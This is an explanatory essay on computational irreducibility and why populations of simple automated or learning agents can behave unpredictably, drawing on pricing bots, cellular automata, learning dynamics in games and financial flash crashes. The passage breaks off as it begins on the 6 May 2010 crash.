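# Unpredictable collective behaviour from populations of simple AI systems

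## When can a system's future be worked out without running it?

Many AI systems now operate among other AI systems. Trading programs respond to prices that other trading programs have moved, a shop's pricing software tracks its competitors' software, and agents built on large language models exchange messages. Each program is a component of a population, and what the whole population does, measured by something like a price or a majority opinion, is its aggregate behaviour. A recurring claim is that the components can each be easy to describe and predict even though nobody can forecast the aggregate behaviour without running the population or simulating it step by step. The opposing view is that broad features of these populations often follow simple laws. Both views depend on an older question from the theory of computation about when a system's future can be worked out with less computation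 than the system itself performs.

### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book, for more than a million dollars each. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen (2011) tracked the listings and traced the prices to the sellers' software. Once a day, profnath's software set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's software set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller, and that bordeebook did not own the book and needed the margin to buy a copy if an order came in.

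If the rival's price stays fixed, each program sets one price and leaves it there. But when the two programs respond to each other, each full round multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268429, so after *n* rounds it is the starting price times 1.268429ⁿ. The price doubles roughly every three rounds, and a copy listed at $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds.

The formula matches the recorded prices very closely. Bordeebook's copy was first listed at $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Two rounds of the formula give a price within a dollar of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw at the end of the following day. He kept watching from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). Ten rounds from the first price give a figure within a hundred dollars of the $23,698,655.93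 peak, which appears in the title of his post.

The sellers evidently didn't foresee this (Eisen remarks that their programs had no sanity check), but they could have worked it out with a pocket calculator. By the same multiplication, with profnath's factor at 0.9983, the price rises without limit if bordeebook's factor is above 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017. Even a 0.2% markup would have done this, only more slowly. The formula doesn't account for the owners, who could step in. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, presumably because somebody had noticed.

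A formula can still predict prices with more than two sellers, as long as every program multiplies some rival's price by a constant. Eisen thought that stranger things could happen with more sellers, and they might, but repeated multiplication would still give all the prices at any later date. Prediction becomes harder when the rules are conditional, such as raising the price if exactly one of two rivals has raised theirs and otherwise leaving it unchanged. One class of systems consists entirely of rules like that.

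### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, which all change together at every step according to one rule about their neighbours. In the elementary kind the grid is a single row and a cell is either black (1) or white (0). Its next colour depends on its own colour and on the colours of the cells to its left and right. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Their numbers come from reading the eight outcomes as a binary number. This is Rule 110:

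| Left, own, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from one black cell on a white row, anyone can work out the first rows by hand:

```
row 0:         1
row 1:        11
row 2:       111
row 3:      1101
row 4:     11111
row 5:    110001
row 6:   1110011
row 7:  11010111
```

Row 3 is worked out from row 2, which has a block of three black cells with white on both sides. The white cell just left of the block has the neighbourhood 001 and turns black. The three black cells have the neighbourhoods 011, 111 and 110, so they become black, white and black. All other cells stay white. The procedure is mechanical, but by row 7 it is already hard to guess what comes next.

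The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by how their patterns look. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives an example of each. Class 1 rules make the row uniform (Rule 250), class 2 rules produce simple repetition (Rule 108), class 3 rules produce patterns that look random (Rule 90), and class 4 rules produce a mixture of regular and irregular structure (Rule 110).

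A pattern's appearance is a poor guide to whether a shortcut exists, as Rule 90 shows. Under this rule, a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row. Starting from a single black cell, row 1,024 has only two black cells, one 1,024 places to the left of the start and the other 1,024 places to the right. In the other rows, each cell's colour can be found by comparing the binary digits of the row number with those of the cell's place in the row, without computing the earlier rows. According to Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, simulating Rule 90 as far as row *n* takes on the order of *n*² cell updates, while writing the row down directly takes on the order of *n* steps. They found no comparable method for Rule 110, or for Rule 30, a class 3 rule with a far messier pattern.

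Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is also universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given a suitable starting row. The programmer encodes a program and its data in that row's pattern of black and white cells, and applying the eight-entry table repeatedly runs the program. Zwirn and Delahaye describe Rule 110 as the simplest rule known to be universal.

### Reducible and irreducible

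Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, introduced the term "computationally irreducible" for a process whose outcome can be found only by direct simulation or observation. A process is reducible if some shorter calculation gives the same result. Wolfram Science, the online edition of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, has a slightly looser wording, in which prediction takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the system's own evolution. The "almost" is needed because a standard theorem lets a programmer redesign any computation to run in a fixed fraction of the steps, such as a half or a hundredth. A method therefore counts as a shortcut only if its speedup keeps growing as the forecast reaches further ahead.

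Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with bacteria that divide once per generation. Reaching generation *n* by adding one bacterium at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions, or over a million for twenty generations. Doubling the total each generation takes twenty steps. Computing 2²⁰ by repeated squaring takes fewer steps and skips most of the generations in between. The first procedure is reducible to the second, and the second to the third.

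Wolfram's argument for irreducibility starts from universality. A universal system can emulate any other, including any device built to predict it, so a device that could always predict the universal system faster than it runs would have to run faster than itself. Zwirn and Delahaye give a related, rigorous argument. Some problems provably need more than a given amount of computing time. If a universal machine could do every computation much faster, everything it emulates would also run faster, and those problems could be solved in less than their proven minimum time. This rules out any general speed-up larger than a small logarithmic factor.

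This result is well established, but it only rules out a method that works for every starting state. Particular starting states may still be easy to predict. For example, an all-white row under Rule 110 stays white for ever. Universality alone also doesn't determine how slowly Rule 110 carries out the computation encoded in it, and if the emulation is inefficient, a faster one may exist.

Wolfram's claims about irreducibility beyond universal systems were conjectures, and in 1985 he mostly presented them that way. He "strongly suspected" that class 4 automata are generally universal, expected most class 3 automata to be irreducible (Rule 90 is an exception), and suggested that irreducibility is common in physics. By 2002 he had a general principle behind these expectations, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to Wolfram Science, it states that almost any system whose behaviour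 is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other system's. The principle is unproven, but if it is true, irreducibility is everywhere.

Zwirn and Delahaye sought a definition of irreducibility that could be used in proofs. Their definition requires every program that computes the *n*th state to produce something close to each earlier state along the way. Requiring exactly the same states would be too strict, they point out, because a program could work with slightly altered copies and correct the last one at the end. Requiring only that no program be faster would leave out the intuition that the intermediate states can't be avoided. Formally, let T(*n*) be the time that the fastest program listing the states in order needs to reach state *n*. The process is irreducible if every program that can compute the *n*th state for any *n* must, on the way, produce data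 from which one fixed procedure recovers each earlier state in turn, in a time that becomes negligible compared with T(*n*)/*n*, the average time per state. For an automaton that takes about *n*² steps to simulate, this allows less time than it takes to write out a new row, so the intermediate data must already be very nearly the row itself.

Any program that computes the *n*th state of such a process can be turned into one that lists all the states in order. Each time the program produces a near-copy of a state, the modified version pauses to recover the true state and write it down. This takes essentially the same time as running the original program. The modified version can't be faster than the fastest program that lists all the states, so the original can't be either. There is therefore no faster way to reach the *n*th state than to work through the states before it.

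It is hard to find a system that meets the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye left open whether Rule 30 or Rule 110 does, and *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes a proof for Rule 110 as still missing. One entry on their list of candidates, the powers of 2 written in base 10, looks wrong. Wolfram Science shows the same sequence as a ten-colour automaton that looks complicated, but whose row *n* can be computed quickly from the binary digits of *n*. This method is repeated squaring again, and with a fast way to multiply long numbers it is faster than row-by-row doubling by a margin that keeps growing, which the theorem forbids. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) also cites work suggesting that whether a system has the property depends on how one represents the problem.

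Computational irreducibility in the strict sense is well defined, but nobody has shown that it applies to the best-known examples. When people call a market or a group of AI agents computationally irreducible, they nearly always mean that no shortcut is known, which is a much weaker claim than that none exists.

### Unforeseen, random, chaotic, undecidable

"Unpredictable" covers several largely unrelated failures of forecasting. The mildest is that nobody tried to make a forecast. When a book's price reached $23 million on Amazon, the two booksellers hadn't foreseen it, but they could have worked it out with arithmetic.

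In Zwirn and Delahaye's sense, a string of digits is random if it has no description much shorter than itself. Nearly all strings are random in this sense, and fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. Row 1,000 of Rule 30 looks disordered but is not random, because the rule's table and the number 1,000 are enough to reproduce it. Irreducibility concerns how long that short description has to run. Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility through the complexity of individual states, but abandoned the idea because a process that outputs only yes or no at each step has no complicated states, yet finding its millionth answer might still require working through all the earlier ones.

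A chaotic system is hard to predict because tiny errors in measuring its starting state grow until they swamp the forecast. This can happen even when a formula gives the state at any step directly. The logistic map, for example, multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, then by 4, and repeats. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after *n* steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), so step 50 can be calculated without working through the first 49. But the formula doubles any error in θ at each step, and after fifty steps an error of one part in 10¹⁵ has grown to the size of the whole range. An elementary automaton raises the opposite difficulty, because its starting row is known exactly but finding a later row may still require computing every row before it.

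A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Wolfram's version for automata is to determine whether a pattern will eventually die out. One can run the automaton for a million steps, but if the pattern is still alive, there is no general bound on how much longer to wait. The difficulty arises because the question covers an unlimited future. The automaton's state at any given step, even step one trillion, is always decidable, since running it gives the answer. Tabatabaei Ghomi stresses that undecidability is also compatible with a great deal of successful prediction, because different algorithms may together settle large families of cases.

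A process can be irreducible even if its rule and exact starting state are known and every step has a definite answer. Forecasting it still takes all the work of running it. The definition describes how that work grows as forecasts reach further ahead, so a better-written program can still finish a short run before the process does. It also applies only to a general procedure, not to a single event, because, as Zwirn and Delahaye note, the fastest program for any one finite result just prints the answer. Calling one particular market crash irreducible is therefore not quite meaningful, since the term can apply only to the market's rules.

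### Simple parts, joined together

Philosophers took up the idea of irreducibility because it seemed to explain how a whole can surprise someone who understands all its parts. Mark Bedau proposed in 1997 that a large-scale feature is weakly emergent when it follows from the interactions of the parts but can be derived only by simulating them. Tabatabaei Ghomi contrasts a pendulum, whose position at any time comes from one cosine formula, with a pinball machine, where one has to follow the ball from bumper to bumper. He doubts that irreducibility can define weak emergence, because it rules out only exact forecasts over unlimited time, and no science makes such forecasts. Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues likewise hold, in *More complex complexity*, that irreducible systems can often still be predicted in less detail, for instance by coarse-graining, which replaces blocks of cells with single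 larger ones.

Rule 110, which updates a row of black and white cells, is the clearest example of how reducible components can form an irreducible whole. Take a single cell and hold its two neighbours fixed. If both are black, the cell changes colour at every step. If only the right one is black, the cell turns black and stays black. In the two remaining cases it never changes. Its colour a million steps from now is therefore easy to work out. Yet rows of these cells can carry out any computation, and no general method can predict what a universal machine will do much faster than the machine does it. It is therefore possible for a population of AI systems to be irreducible even if each system is reducible. To establish this for an actual population, one would need to show that there is no shortcut to the quantity being forecast, not just that the outcome surprised people.

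The AI systems whose collective behaviour is called unpredictable are simple in different ways. Some follow fixed rules, as the bookselling programs did, and others learn by trial and error. In basic Q-learning, a program keeps an estimate of the reward from each action. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another, and after each try it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward it received. If an action always gives the same reward and the program moves its estimate a tenth of the way each time, the error after *n* tries is 0.9ⁿ of the original error. This is another one-line formula, but it stops working once the rewards depend on what other learners are doing.

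Beckage and colleagues argue that living and social systems are irreducible in a deeper way than physical ones because their rules change as they run. A Q-learner does not really fit this description. Its behaviour changes as it updates its estimates of each action's value, but the update rule stays the same. If we count the estimates as part of its state, a Q-learner is a fixed-rule system that makes some choices at random. A shortcut for such a system would have to predict either the probability of each outcome or the result of one run with the random draws already fixed.

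Agents built on large language models are simple only in their role. An agent's whole job may be to keep a price just below the cheapest rival's, but the model computes each reply from billions of learned numbers and usually picks its words partly by chance. No formula gives the reply in advance. Such an agent can be predicted, if at all, only by testing it many times and recording how often it gives each response. This makes it less predictable than a pricing rule, and the results hold only for the test conditions, which messages from other agents can change.

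## How can simple learning agents become unpredictable together?

When learners affect one another's rewards, their collective behaviour depends on the learning dynamic, the rule by which agents change their behaviour in response to past payoffs. Some of the most complete results concern multiplicative weights, a rule that is common in machine learning and simple enough to calculate for a whole population of learners with a pocket calculator.

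### Two routes to work

In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) analysed a large population of drivers who make the same trip every day and choose between two routes. Each route's travel time is proportional to the number of drivers on it. Each driver takes route 1 with probability *x*, and because the population is so large, *x* is also the share of drivers on that route. After each trip, every driver multiplies each route's probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that route's travel time, where ε is a learning rate between 0 and 1, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. The slower route loses probability, and it loses more when ε is large.

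One driver in unchanging traffic is as predictable as one of the booksellers' programs. If route 1 always costs *c* more than route 2, the ratio of the driver's two probabilities shrinks by the factor (1 − ε)ᶜ every day, so its value on any later day takes one line to compute. When everyone is learning, though, the cost difference changes with *x*, and the share on route 1 goes from *x* to

*x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) exp(*a*(*x* − *b*))).

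Here *b* is the share of traffic on route 1 at which the two routes are equally good, so no driver can gain by switching alone (a Nash equilibrium). The number *a* is *N* ln(1/(1 − ε)), where *N* is the amount of traffic in suitable units. More traffic and faster learning both increase *a*, so they have the same effect.

To see whether the population settles at *b*, it helps to track the odds, *x*/(1 − *x*). The formula multiplies the odds by exp(−*a*(*x* − *b*)) each day, so their logarithm falls by *a*(*x* − *b*). Suppose that the share is slightly too high, by an amount *d*. The log-odds then fall by *ad*. Near *b*, a small change in the log-odds changes the share by *b*(1 − *b*) times as much, so the next day's gap is

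(1 − *ab*(1 − *b*)) *d*.

The gap shrinks towards zero if the factor in front of *d* lies between −1 and 1, so *ab*(1 − *b*) must be below 2. For *b* = 0.7, this means *a* must be below about 9.5. If *a* is higher, the drivers all react to the same congestion on the same day and overshoot the equilibrium by more than they missed it the day before.

Chotibut and colleagues call the corresponding amount of traffic the system's carrying capacity. With *b* = 0.7 and a learning rate of 0.01, it is about 950 units. A learning rate ten times smaller raises it to about 9,500, but every fixed learning rate has a limit.

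The table gives the share on route 1 for four values of *a*, with *b* = 0.7 and a starting share of 0.2.

| Day | *a* = 8 | *a* = 11 | *a* = 15 | *a* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.681 | 0.729 | 0.838 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.394 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 0.691 | 0.749 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.706 | 0.635 | 0.472 | 0.974 |
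| 6 | 0.696 | 0.781 | 0.965 | 0.136 |
| 7 | 0.703 | 0.594 | 0.340 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.698 | 0.824 | 0.991 | 0.969 |

With *a* = 8, each miss is about two-thirds the size of the previous one and on the opposite side, and the share settles at 0.7. With *a* = 11, the misses grow until, after about two weeks, the share alternates between 0.90 and 0.50. With *a* = 15, the share fluctuates without repeating in the first twenty days. With *a* = 20, it is regular again, following a three-day cycle of roughly 0.97, 0.13 and almost 1.

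### Chaos, and what it leaves predictable

Whether chaos is possible depends on *b*. Chotibut and colleagues prove that if the two routes are identical (*b* = 0.5), the share converges to one half for every *a* up to 8. Above 8, the share ends up in a two-day cycle from all but a countable set of starting points, and chaos never appears. For any other *b*, they prove that the system is always chaotic once *a* exceeds some threshold, but they don't compute the threshold.

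Their proof relies on finding a cycle of length three. In 1975, Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke published a proof that a continuous one-dimensional map with such a cycle also has an uncountable set of starting points where the trajectories from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but never stay together. This behaviour is called Li–Yorke chaos. An older theorem by Aleksandr Sharkovsky implies that such a map also has cycles of every other length.

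For *b* = 0.7, you can check by hand that *a* = 20 is large enough. After three days, a population that starts at 0.94 ends up higher, at 0.975, and one that starts at 0.99 ends up lower, at 0.899. Because the map is continuous, some starting share between 0.94 and 0.99 must return exactly to itself after three days. The only shares that never move are 0, 0.7 and 1, so this is a true three-day cycle, and the theorem applies.

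But in the table's *a* = 20 column, the share soon repeats every three days. Chaotic starting points exist, but an ordinary run never shows them, so a proof of Li–Yorke chaos doesn't establish that the traffic is hard to forecast. At *a* = 15 it is hard to forecast, and this can be seen without a theorem. Starting shares of 0.20 and 0.21 give similar figures for the first week, but by day 21 the first population has about 68% of its drivers on route 1 and the second about 30%.

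Even there, the long-run average of *x* is completely predictable. Chotibut and colleagues prove that it equals *b* for every *a* and every starting share strictly between 0 and 1. The log-odds fall by *a*(*x* − *b*) each day, so the average gap between *x* and *b* over *T* days is the total fall in the log-odds divided by *aT*. The total fall can't grow without limit, because a share close to 1 gets pushed down and a share close to 0 gets pushed up, so the average gap shrinks to zero as *T* grows. At *a* = 15 and a start of 0.2, the log-odds never move more than 7.5 from where they began, so after 1,000 days the average share must be within 0.0005 of 0.7. An observer can therefore predict the three-year average almost exactly without being able to predict which route will be crowded on a given day in the third year.

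The average cost is less obliging. It depends on how far the share strays from *b*, and Chotibut and colleagues find that, relative to the lowest possible cost, it equals

1 + Var(*x*) / (*b*(1 − *b*)),

where Var(*x*) is the average squared gap between *x* and *b*. Below the threshold the variance is zero and the drivers' selfish choices are collectively optimal. With *a* = 11 the two-day cycle costs 19% more than the optimum, and with *a* = 20 the three-day cycle costs 78% more. A share that lies between 0 and 1 and averages *b* can't have a variance above *b*(1 − *b*), so in this model the cost never quite doubles. Two identical routes with very heavy traffic come close, because nearly the whole population takes one route on one day and the other on the next.

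For some asymmetric pairs of routes (for example, *b* = 0.61), two different cycles are both stable over a range of traffic levels. The starting share determines which cycle the drivers end up in. Both cycles have the same average share but different costs, so the rule and the amount of traffic are not enough to predict the cost of the commute.

Designers of learning algorithms often slow the learning down over time, which can end the chaos. Chotibut and colleagues point out that this can take a very long time in a large population, and that it never works if traffic grows fast enough to compensate. If the learning rate on day *n* is 1/√*n*, traffic that grows in proportion to √*n* keeps the system chaotic forever. Their results also hold under most changes to the model. With three or more routes, chaos appears at high enough traffic whatever the cost coefficients are. It also appears on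 two unequal routes whose costs rise as a power of the traffic, though the average share may then differ from the equilibrium share.

None of this shows that the traffic is computationally irreducible. Applying the formula 1,000 times gives the share on day 1,000, and nobody has shown that a quicker way is impossible.

### From rock-paper-scissors to random games

The drivers interact only through one number, the share on route 1. In most games, each player has several moves and responds to the others' whole strategies, so the strategies can change in more complicated ways. Theorists often study such games with the replicator dynamic, a version of multiplicative weights in which players learn continuously instead of once a day. The probability of each move grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff, so moves that do worse than average become less likely.

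As Chotibut and colleagues recount, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that when two players learn rock-paper-scissors by the replicator dynamic, their strategies can change chaotically and never reach the equilibrium. They showed this by computing Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. Each player has three probabilities that add up to 1, so four numbers describe the whole system. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos even in games with two players and only two moves each, when learning happens in separate rounds.

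*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) examined how typical these examples are by generating games at random. Each game had two players with 50 possible moves each. The payoffs for every pair of moves came from a normal distribution and stayed fixed while the players learned. One setting, Γ, controlled how far the players' interests conflicted. At Γ = −1 one player's gain was exactly the other's loss, and at Γ = 0 the two payoffs were unrelated.

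The players learned by experience-weighted attraction, a rule that economists have fitted to people's behaviour in laboratory games. Each player keeps a score for every move. After each round, each score loses a fraction α of its value, and the player adds the average payoff that the move would have earned against the opponent's current strategy. The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(β × score). When α = 0, players forget nothing and the rule is again multiplicative weights, with β as the learning rate.

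Each player's 50 probabilities must add up to 1, so the state of the game consists of 98 independent numbers. Galla and Farmer simulated at least ten random games for each combination of Γ and α, with β fixed at 0.01. When the players had short memories and nearly opposite interests, their strategies converged. When they had long memories and nearly unrelated payoffs, their strategies usually kept changing forever, in repeating cycles or in chaos. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point. In the most complicated runs, the probability of a move could stay as low as 10⁻⁷² for long stretches before the move became highly likely.

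Galla and Farmer also measured the dimension of the chaos, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the long-run motion. An observer can forecast low-dimensional chaos for a while by searching the record for a similar moment and seeing what followed. In high-dimensional chaos, similar moments recur so rarely that no realistic amount of data is enough for this method. Galla and Farmer conjecture from this that some games are unlearnable by any algorithm that works from past data, but they tested only one learning rule.

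More players make convergence rarer. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the design to any number of players. They could simulate only small games, because ten players with ten moves each require a hundred billion random payoffs. For larger games, they used methods from the physics of disordered materials to calculate where convergence to a single fixed point should break down as the number of moves goes to infinity. The range of settings in which players reliably converge shrinks as players are added and appears to vanish as their number goes to infinity. In two-player games of pure conflict, chaos appears only in the limit where the players forget nothing, but with three or more players it appears over a range of memory lengths.

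Sanders and colleagues conclude that complex behaviour may be the norm in complicated games with many players. But their "complex" region includes more than chaos. When the players' interests align and their memories are long, their strategies settle at one of many fixed points, depending on where they start. Once the players are near a fixed point, they are easy to predict.

The payoffs were also random, so knowing what one move earns reveals nothing about what any other move earns. Real games usually have more structure. A shop that charges $9.99 earns almost what it would earn at $10, and a crowded road is slower for everyone on it. The frequency of chaos in random games is therefore weak evidence of its frequency in the games that deployed AI systems play. It still shows that learners don't generally converge, and that they can fail to converge without any special arrangement of payoffs.

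### Learning that computes

Learning that can carry out arbitrary computations is unpredictable in a stronger sense than chaos is. In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) showed that the replicator dynamic in a two-player game can approximate essentially any smooth system to any desired accuracy. They built, for example, a game whose learning traces out the Lorenz attractor, the butterfly-shaped figure often used to illustrate chaos. They used the same technique in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) to build a game whose learning can simulate any Turing machine.

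A Turing machine is a standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of internal states, one of which means "halt". The proof takes several steps to turn such a machine into a game.

It first turns the machine's situation into three whole numbers, so that each step of the computation becomes arithmetic. One is the number of the current internal state, and the other two record the tape on either side of the head, read outwards from the head. If the tape reads 5 3 7 2 and the head is on the 7, the right-hand number is 7 + 2 × 10 = 27 and the left-hand number is 3 + 5 × 10 = 53. When the head moves one place to the right, the right-hand number becomes 2 and the left-hand number becomes 7 + 3 × 10 + 5 × 100 = 537.

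The next step is to turn the arithmetic into smooth motion. Daniel Graça and colleagues found polynomial differential equations whose solution passes through the right numbers in order. Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and Daniel Peralta-Salas then mapped the motion onto a sphere in 18-dimensional space, using polynomials of degree 58, which keeps it bounded. Andrade and colleagues added a term that pulls nearby trajectories onto the sphere, and shifted the coordinates so that all 18 stay positive.

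The last step turns the polynomials into payoffs. Each variable's growth rate is a weighted sum of products such as *x*²*y*. The growth rate of *x*²*y* is twice the growth rate of *x* plus the growth rate of *y*, so it is also a weighted sum of products. Treating each product as a new variable makes every growth rate a weighted sum of variables. These are the equations of an ecological model in which each species helps or harms the others at a fixed rate. A standard conversion adds one more species and replaces population sizes with shares of the total. The result is exactly a replicator dynamic, in which the species are moves and the weights are the entries of the payoff matrix.

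The machine's program and input determine the players' starting strategy. The machine halts with a given output if and only if the strategy later enters a particular region. Since the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can always determine whether learning in this game will take a given starting strategy to a given region.

The game has only two players, and each is easy to predict if its opponent never changes strategy. Under the replicator dynamic, the weight of each move then changes exponentially at a fixed rate, so one formula gives the probabilities at any later time. But when two such learners adapt to each other, they can run any program, as a row of individually trivial cells can in Rule 110.

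The simplicity of the players is somewhat misleading, because the payoffs are complex. Andrade and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of moves of "76 choose 18" plus one, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁷. They think this is much higher than necessary, but constructing the underlying equations for a universal machine would still be hard in practice. The proof does not suggest that a game designed for another purpose would have this property.

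The proof also relies on exact real numbers. The tape can be arbitrarily long, but the strategies lie in a bounded space, so as tapes get longer, different tapes correspond to strategies that are closer and closer together. Any fixed amount of rounding or noise eventually makes some of them indistinguishable. Every digital learner rounds, and most choose some actions at random, which adds noise.

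The assumption of continuous time also matters, because actual learning algorithms move in discrete steps. Andrade and colleagues show that multiplicative weights with a small enough step size can simulate any Turing machine whose outcome can be determined within a fixed number of its own steps. But the error relative to the continuous version can grow exponentially, so no single step size works for machines that may run indefinitely. With a fixed limit on the machine's steps, nothing is undecidable. In 2022 they left open whether multiplicative weights can simulate every Turing machine, and expected an answer to need new methods.

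They also infer that whether learning converges to an equilibrium is undecidable, because it is a special case of whether learning reaches a given region. This inference seems too quick, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be easy. The halting problem is undecidable in general, for example, but a program without loops always halts. The regions in their proof represent halted machines with particular outputs, so a proof about equilibria would have to connect those regions to equilibria.

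### When learners settle down

One can sometimes tell in advance that a population of learners will converge. The routing game, for example, is a potential game, which means that a single quantity, the potential, falls whenever one player switches to a better move. With two routes, the potential is a smooth function with a single minimum at *b*. Drivers who learn slowly move down towards this minimum, while drivers who learn fast overshoot it and end up at a higher potential on the other side. A potential therefore guarantees convergence only if the learning steps are small enough, which in this game means that *ab*(1 − *b*) must stay below 2.

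"Small" refers to the population's combined step, so a learning rate that is safe for a thousand drivers may be unstable for ten thousand, even if each driver learns in the same way. Staggering the updates helps because it shrinks the combined step. If only half the drivers reconsidered on any one day, the share would move half as far near the equilibrium, and the limit on *a* would double.

Forgetting stabilises learners in a different way. In the random games, a move's score can never exceed the largest payoff divided by α, so the exponent that sets its probability is at most β/α times the largest payoff. If that limit is small, every move keeps nearly the same probability whatever the opponents do. A change in one player's strategy then hardly affects the others, and trajectories from different starting points converge. This is why Sanders and colleagues find a unique fixed point whenever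 α is large compared with β. These players are predictable mostly because they have learned so little that they choose almost at random.

A better learning rule can't guarantee convergence in every game. Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, report a 2023 result that in at least one game, no dynamic leads from every starting point to the Nash equilibria. In wireless networks, convergence that is guaranteed in theory can be too slow to matter. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations in which 20 mobile devices repeatedly chose among three networks, a congestion problem much like the drivers'. Devices using multiplicative weights or a common variant of it failed to settle, and did worse than devices that greedily picked whichever network looked best.

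Even when learners don't converge, it can be possible to predict which part of the game they will end up in. Hakim and colleagues draw a map whose points are the possible combinations of moves, with an arrow from one point to another wherever a single player could make that switch without doing worse. They use the term sink equilibria for groups of points with arrows leading in and none leading out. For a noisy version of the replicator dynamic, they show how to compute the probability of ending up in each sink from a given combination of moves, in a time that grows only slightly faster than the size of the map. The method predicts where the players end up but not the path they take, and its model includes the noise that would ruin a simulated Turing machine. It needs the full list of payoffs, which for ten players with ten moves each is the same hundred billion numbers that Sanders and colleagues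 couldn't fit into a simulation. When a shorter description generates the payoffs, as in games where each player interacts only with a few neighbours, even finding the sinks can be intractable.

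## How did simple automated rules produce flash crashes?

The best-documented failures of interacting automated systems come from financial markets. Most of the programs involved did no learning and followed fixed rules, such as selling when a price falls or trading faster when the market is busy. Together they produced flash crashes, which are rapid, deep price falls that usually reverse at least partly within minutes or hours. Most explanations of these crashes involve a positive feedback loop, in which a falling price triggers sales that push the price down further.

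### The forced-selling loop

An investment fund might hold assets worth 100, bought with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own (its equity). Its rule is to keep its leverage, which is assets divided by equity, at 10. If the price of its assets falls by 1%, the assets are worth 99, the debt is still 90 and the equity is 9, so leverage rises to 11. With equity of 9, the fund can hold only 90 of assets, so it sells 9 and repays some of its debt. The 1% fall has forced it to sell 9% of its original holdings. For a fund that keeps its leverage at *L*, each 1% fall forces it to sell (*L* − 1)% of its holdings.

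These sales lower the price again. Suppose that selling a fraction *s* of the fund's assets lowers the price by *k* × *s*, so *k* is larger in a market that absorbs sales badly. Each fall is then *k*(*L* − 1) times the one before. If this multiplier is below 1, the falls shrink towards zero and add up to the first fall divided by 1 − *k*(*L* − 1). With *k* = 0.05 the multiplier is 0.45, and a 1% shock becomes a total fall of 1.8%. With *k* = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.9 and the total is 10%. With *k* = 0.12 it is 1.08, so each fall is larger than the last until new buyers arrive or the fund has nothing left to sell.

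The fund is as predictable as the two booksellers' programs, and one line of arithmetic gives the result. But the forecast depends on an accurate estimate of *k*. Near the threshold, raising *k* from 0.1 to 0.1056 doubles the total fall from 10% to 20%. As in chaotic systems, the difficulty is measuring precisely enough, and more computing power does not solve it.

*k* also changes during a crash. It depends largely on market makers, firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. They try not to hold much of anything for long, so when prices move violently, many of them reduce their offers or withdraw, often automatically. The same sale then moves the price further. A loop that was stable in the morning can become unstable by the afternoon, even if no fund has borrowed more.

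Stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a chosen level, can deepen a fall. In the example of the fund with *k* = 0.05, a 1% shock ends in a 1.82% fall. If other investors have stop orders 1.8% below the starting price, for a fifth as many assets as the fund holds, those sales lower the price by another 1%, the loop turns that into another 1.82%, and the total fall is about 3.6%. If the stop orders were 1.9% below the starting price, they would not be triggered, and the fall would end at 1.82%. No smooth formula captures this jump. Someone with the full list of stop orders could work down it from the highest price to the lowest and find where the fall ends without simulating every trade, but in an ordinary market nobody outside the exchange has that list.

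### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The most closely studied flash crash took place on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. American share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell by another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the crash. Their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, published that September, traces it to a large automated sale in a market already short of buyers.

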